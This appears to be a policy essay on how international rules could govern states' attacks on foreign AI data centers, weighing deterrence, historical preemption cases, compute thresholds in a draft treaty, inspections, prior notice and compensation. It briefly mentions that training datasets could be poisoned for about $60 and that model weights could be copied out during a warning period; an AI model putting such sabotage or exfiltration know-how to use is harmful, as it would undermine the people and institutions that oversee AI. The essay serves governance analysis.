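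The leading hosts of advanced AI could also retaliate. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and neither can currently protect above-ground data centers from hypersonic missiles, so a state that bombed a rival's data center would put its own at risk. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability under this kind of threat depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's projects. A small country that hosts a foreign company's data center usually can't do either, so it lacks this protection.

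Distance limits the number of possible attackers, though less than it seems. Few countries could bomb a data center on another continent, but Iran used drones to reach data centers in neighboring countries. Cyber sabotage can be even cheaper. Kurosaki cites research showing that an attacker could have corrupted parts of the datasets used to train major AI models for as little as $60.

Governments could have more use for a public justification for attacking AI projects if AI companies improve their security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if frontier projects become very hard to sabotage, deterrence would rest only on the threat of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. A government would also find a missile attack harder to deny than malware.

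A doctrine would probably have little effect on whether the United States and China attack each other's AI projects. It could matter more when a strong state accuses a weaker one and wants to threaten it openly or get allies to join in sanctions. Russia's threat to Georgia in 2002 is a better guide to that situation than the nuclear standoff.

### Safeguards against copying

To prevent misuse, Scher and colleagues' treaty forbids members to use it as a "pretext" for seizing territory or changing a regime, and requires them to state publicly what an operation targets and when it will stop. The statement would be useful because others could compare it with what the state hit. The ban on pretexts would be less effective by itself. In 2002 the Bush administration warned other nations not to use preemption as a pretext, and within months Indian ministers claimed a right to preemptive action.

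A published threshold would leave states less free to call anything dangerous. The draft treaty would ban new training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. An accusing state would then have to allege a specific breach, which Putin never did when he complained of "bandit sorties" from Georgia. But a low limit also gives accusers many targets. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, was trained with about four times that many operations. If many countries have a company over the limit, an accuser can choose whichever country it wants to hurt.

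A numerical limit on computation is also based on a project's size, not its danger. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could reach the same ability three years later with a twenty-seventh of the computation. To slow this down, they would ban research into better training methods. If the ban failed, someone would have to keep lowering the limit, and states would argue over who should do it.

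Outside inspection would probably have helped most in the disputes about facts. In 2002 Georgia offered to let OSCE experts visit any site, and in 2025 Pakistan offered to join a neutral investigation after the Pahalgam attack. Both were the accused states, and their accusers were free to ignore the offers. A better rule would forbid the accuser from using force until it had accepted a genuine offer and seen the results of the inspection or investigation.

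Under the draft treaty, a host would have to open a site within 24 hours of the Council's request, and the host and the accuser would both approve the inspectors. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI systems could do some of the checking and report only whether the site complied, which would protect trade secrets. Like INTERPOL's examination of the FARC computers, though, an inspection has limits. Inspectors might establish what the chips are doing at the time of the visit but not what the company did a month earlier.

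Prior notice would have exposed the weakness of Israel's case in 2025, since Israel apparently never asked Qatar to expel Hamas's leaders before bombing them. Colombia had a better reason not to give notice, because Reyes could have left his camp within minutes. A company can't move thousands of chips that fast, so an accuser would usually have time to warn the host before bombing the chips. But someone could copy the AI's weights out of the building during the warning period. The draft treaty gives an accused member 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, but a state that declares an emergency could act sooner.

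Terranova also proposes that states set out facts about both countries' abilities in their Article 51 letters. This would improve on Iran's letter of 30 April 2026, which cited monitoring data without including any.

Requiring collective approval before any use of force would have stopped every strike in the historical cases, because the Security Council authorized none of them. That is its strength, but its main problem is that it would also stop a justified strike if a permanent member protected the host. The draft treaty's Council has two founding members, the countries with the most advanced AI. If it judged strikes by consensus, as it does inspections, each could block a finding against itself. A wider body might be fairer, since the OAS found against Colombia in 2008 even though the United States supported Colombia. Powerful states have little reason to give such a body control over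 their use of force, so they are more likely to accept its control over sanctions.

Limits on the remedy would have mattered in Lebanon in 2006, when Israel bombed infrastructure partly to pressure the government. They would do less to remove the commercial motive in an AI case, because even a precise strike on one data center harms a competitor. Temporary measures are safer. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention joint off-switches, which could stop a suspicious project without destroying it. The owner could restart the project if inspectors found nothing.

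States could also agree in advance that an accuser pays for the damage if its accusation proves wrong. After the International Court of Justice ruled against Uganda, Congo waited more than 16 years for the Court to set its compensation. If the accuser paid a deposit before the operation, an innocent host would be compensated sooner, and falsely accusing a competitor would be less profitable.
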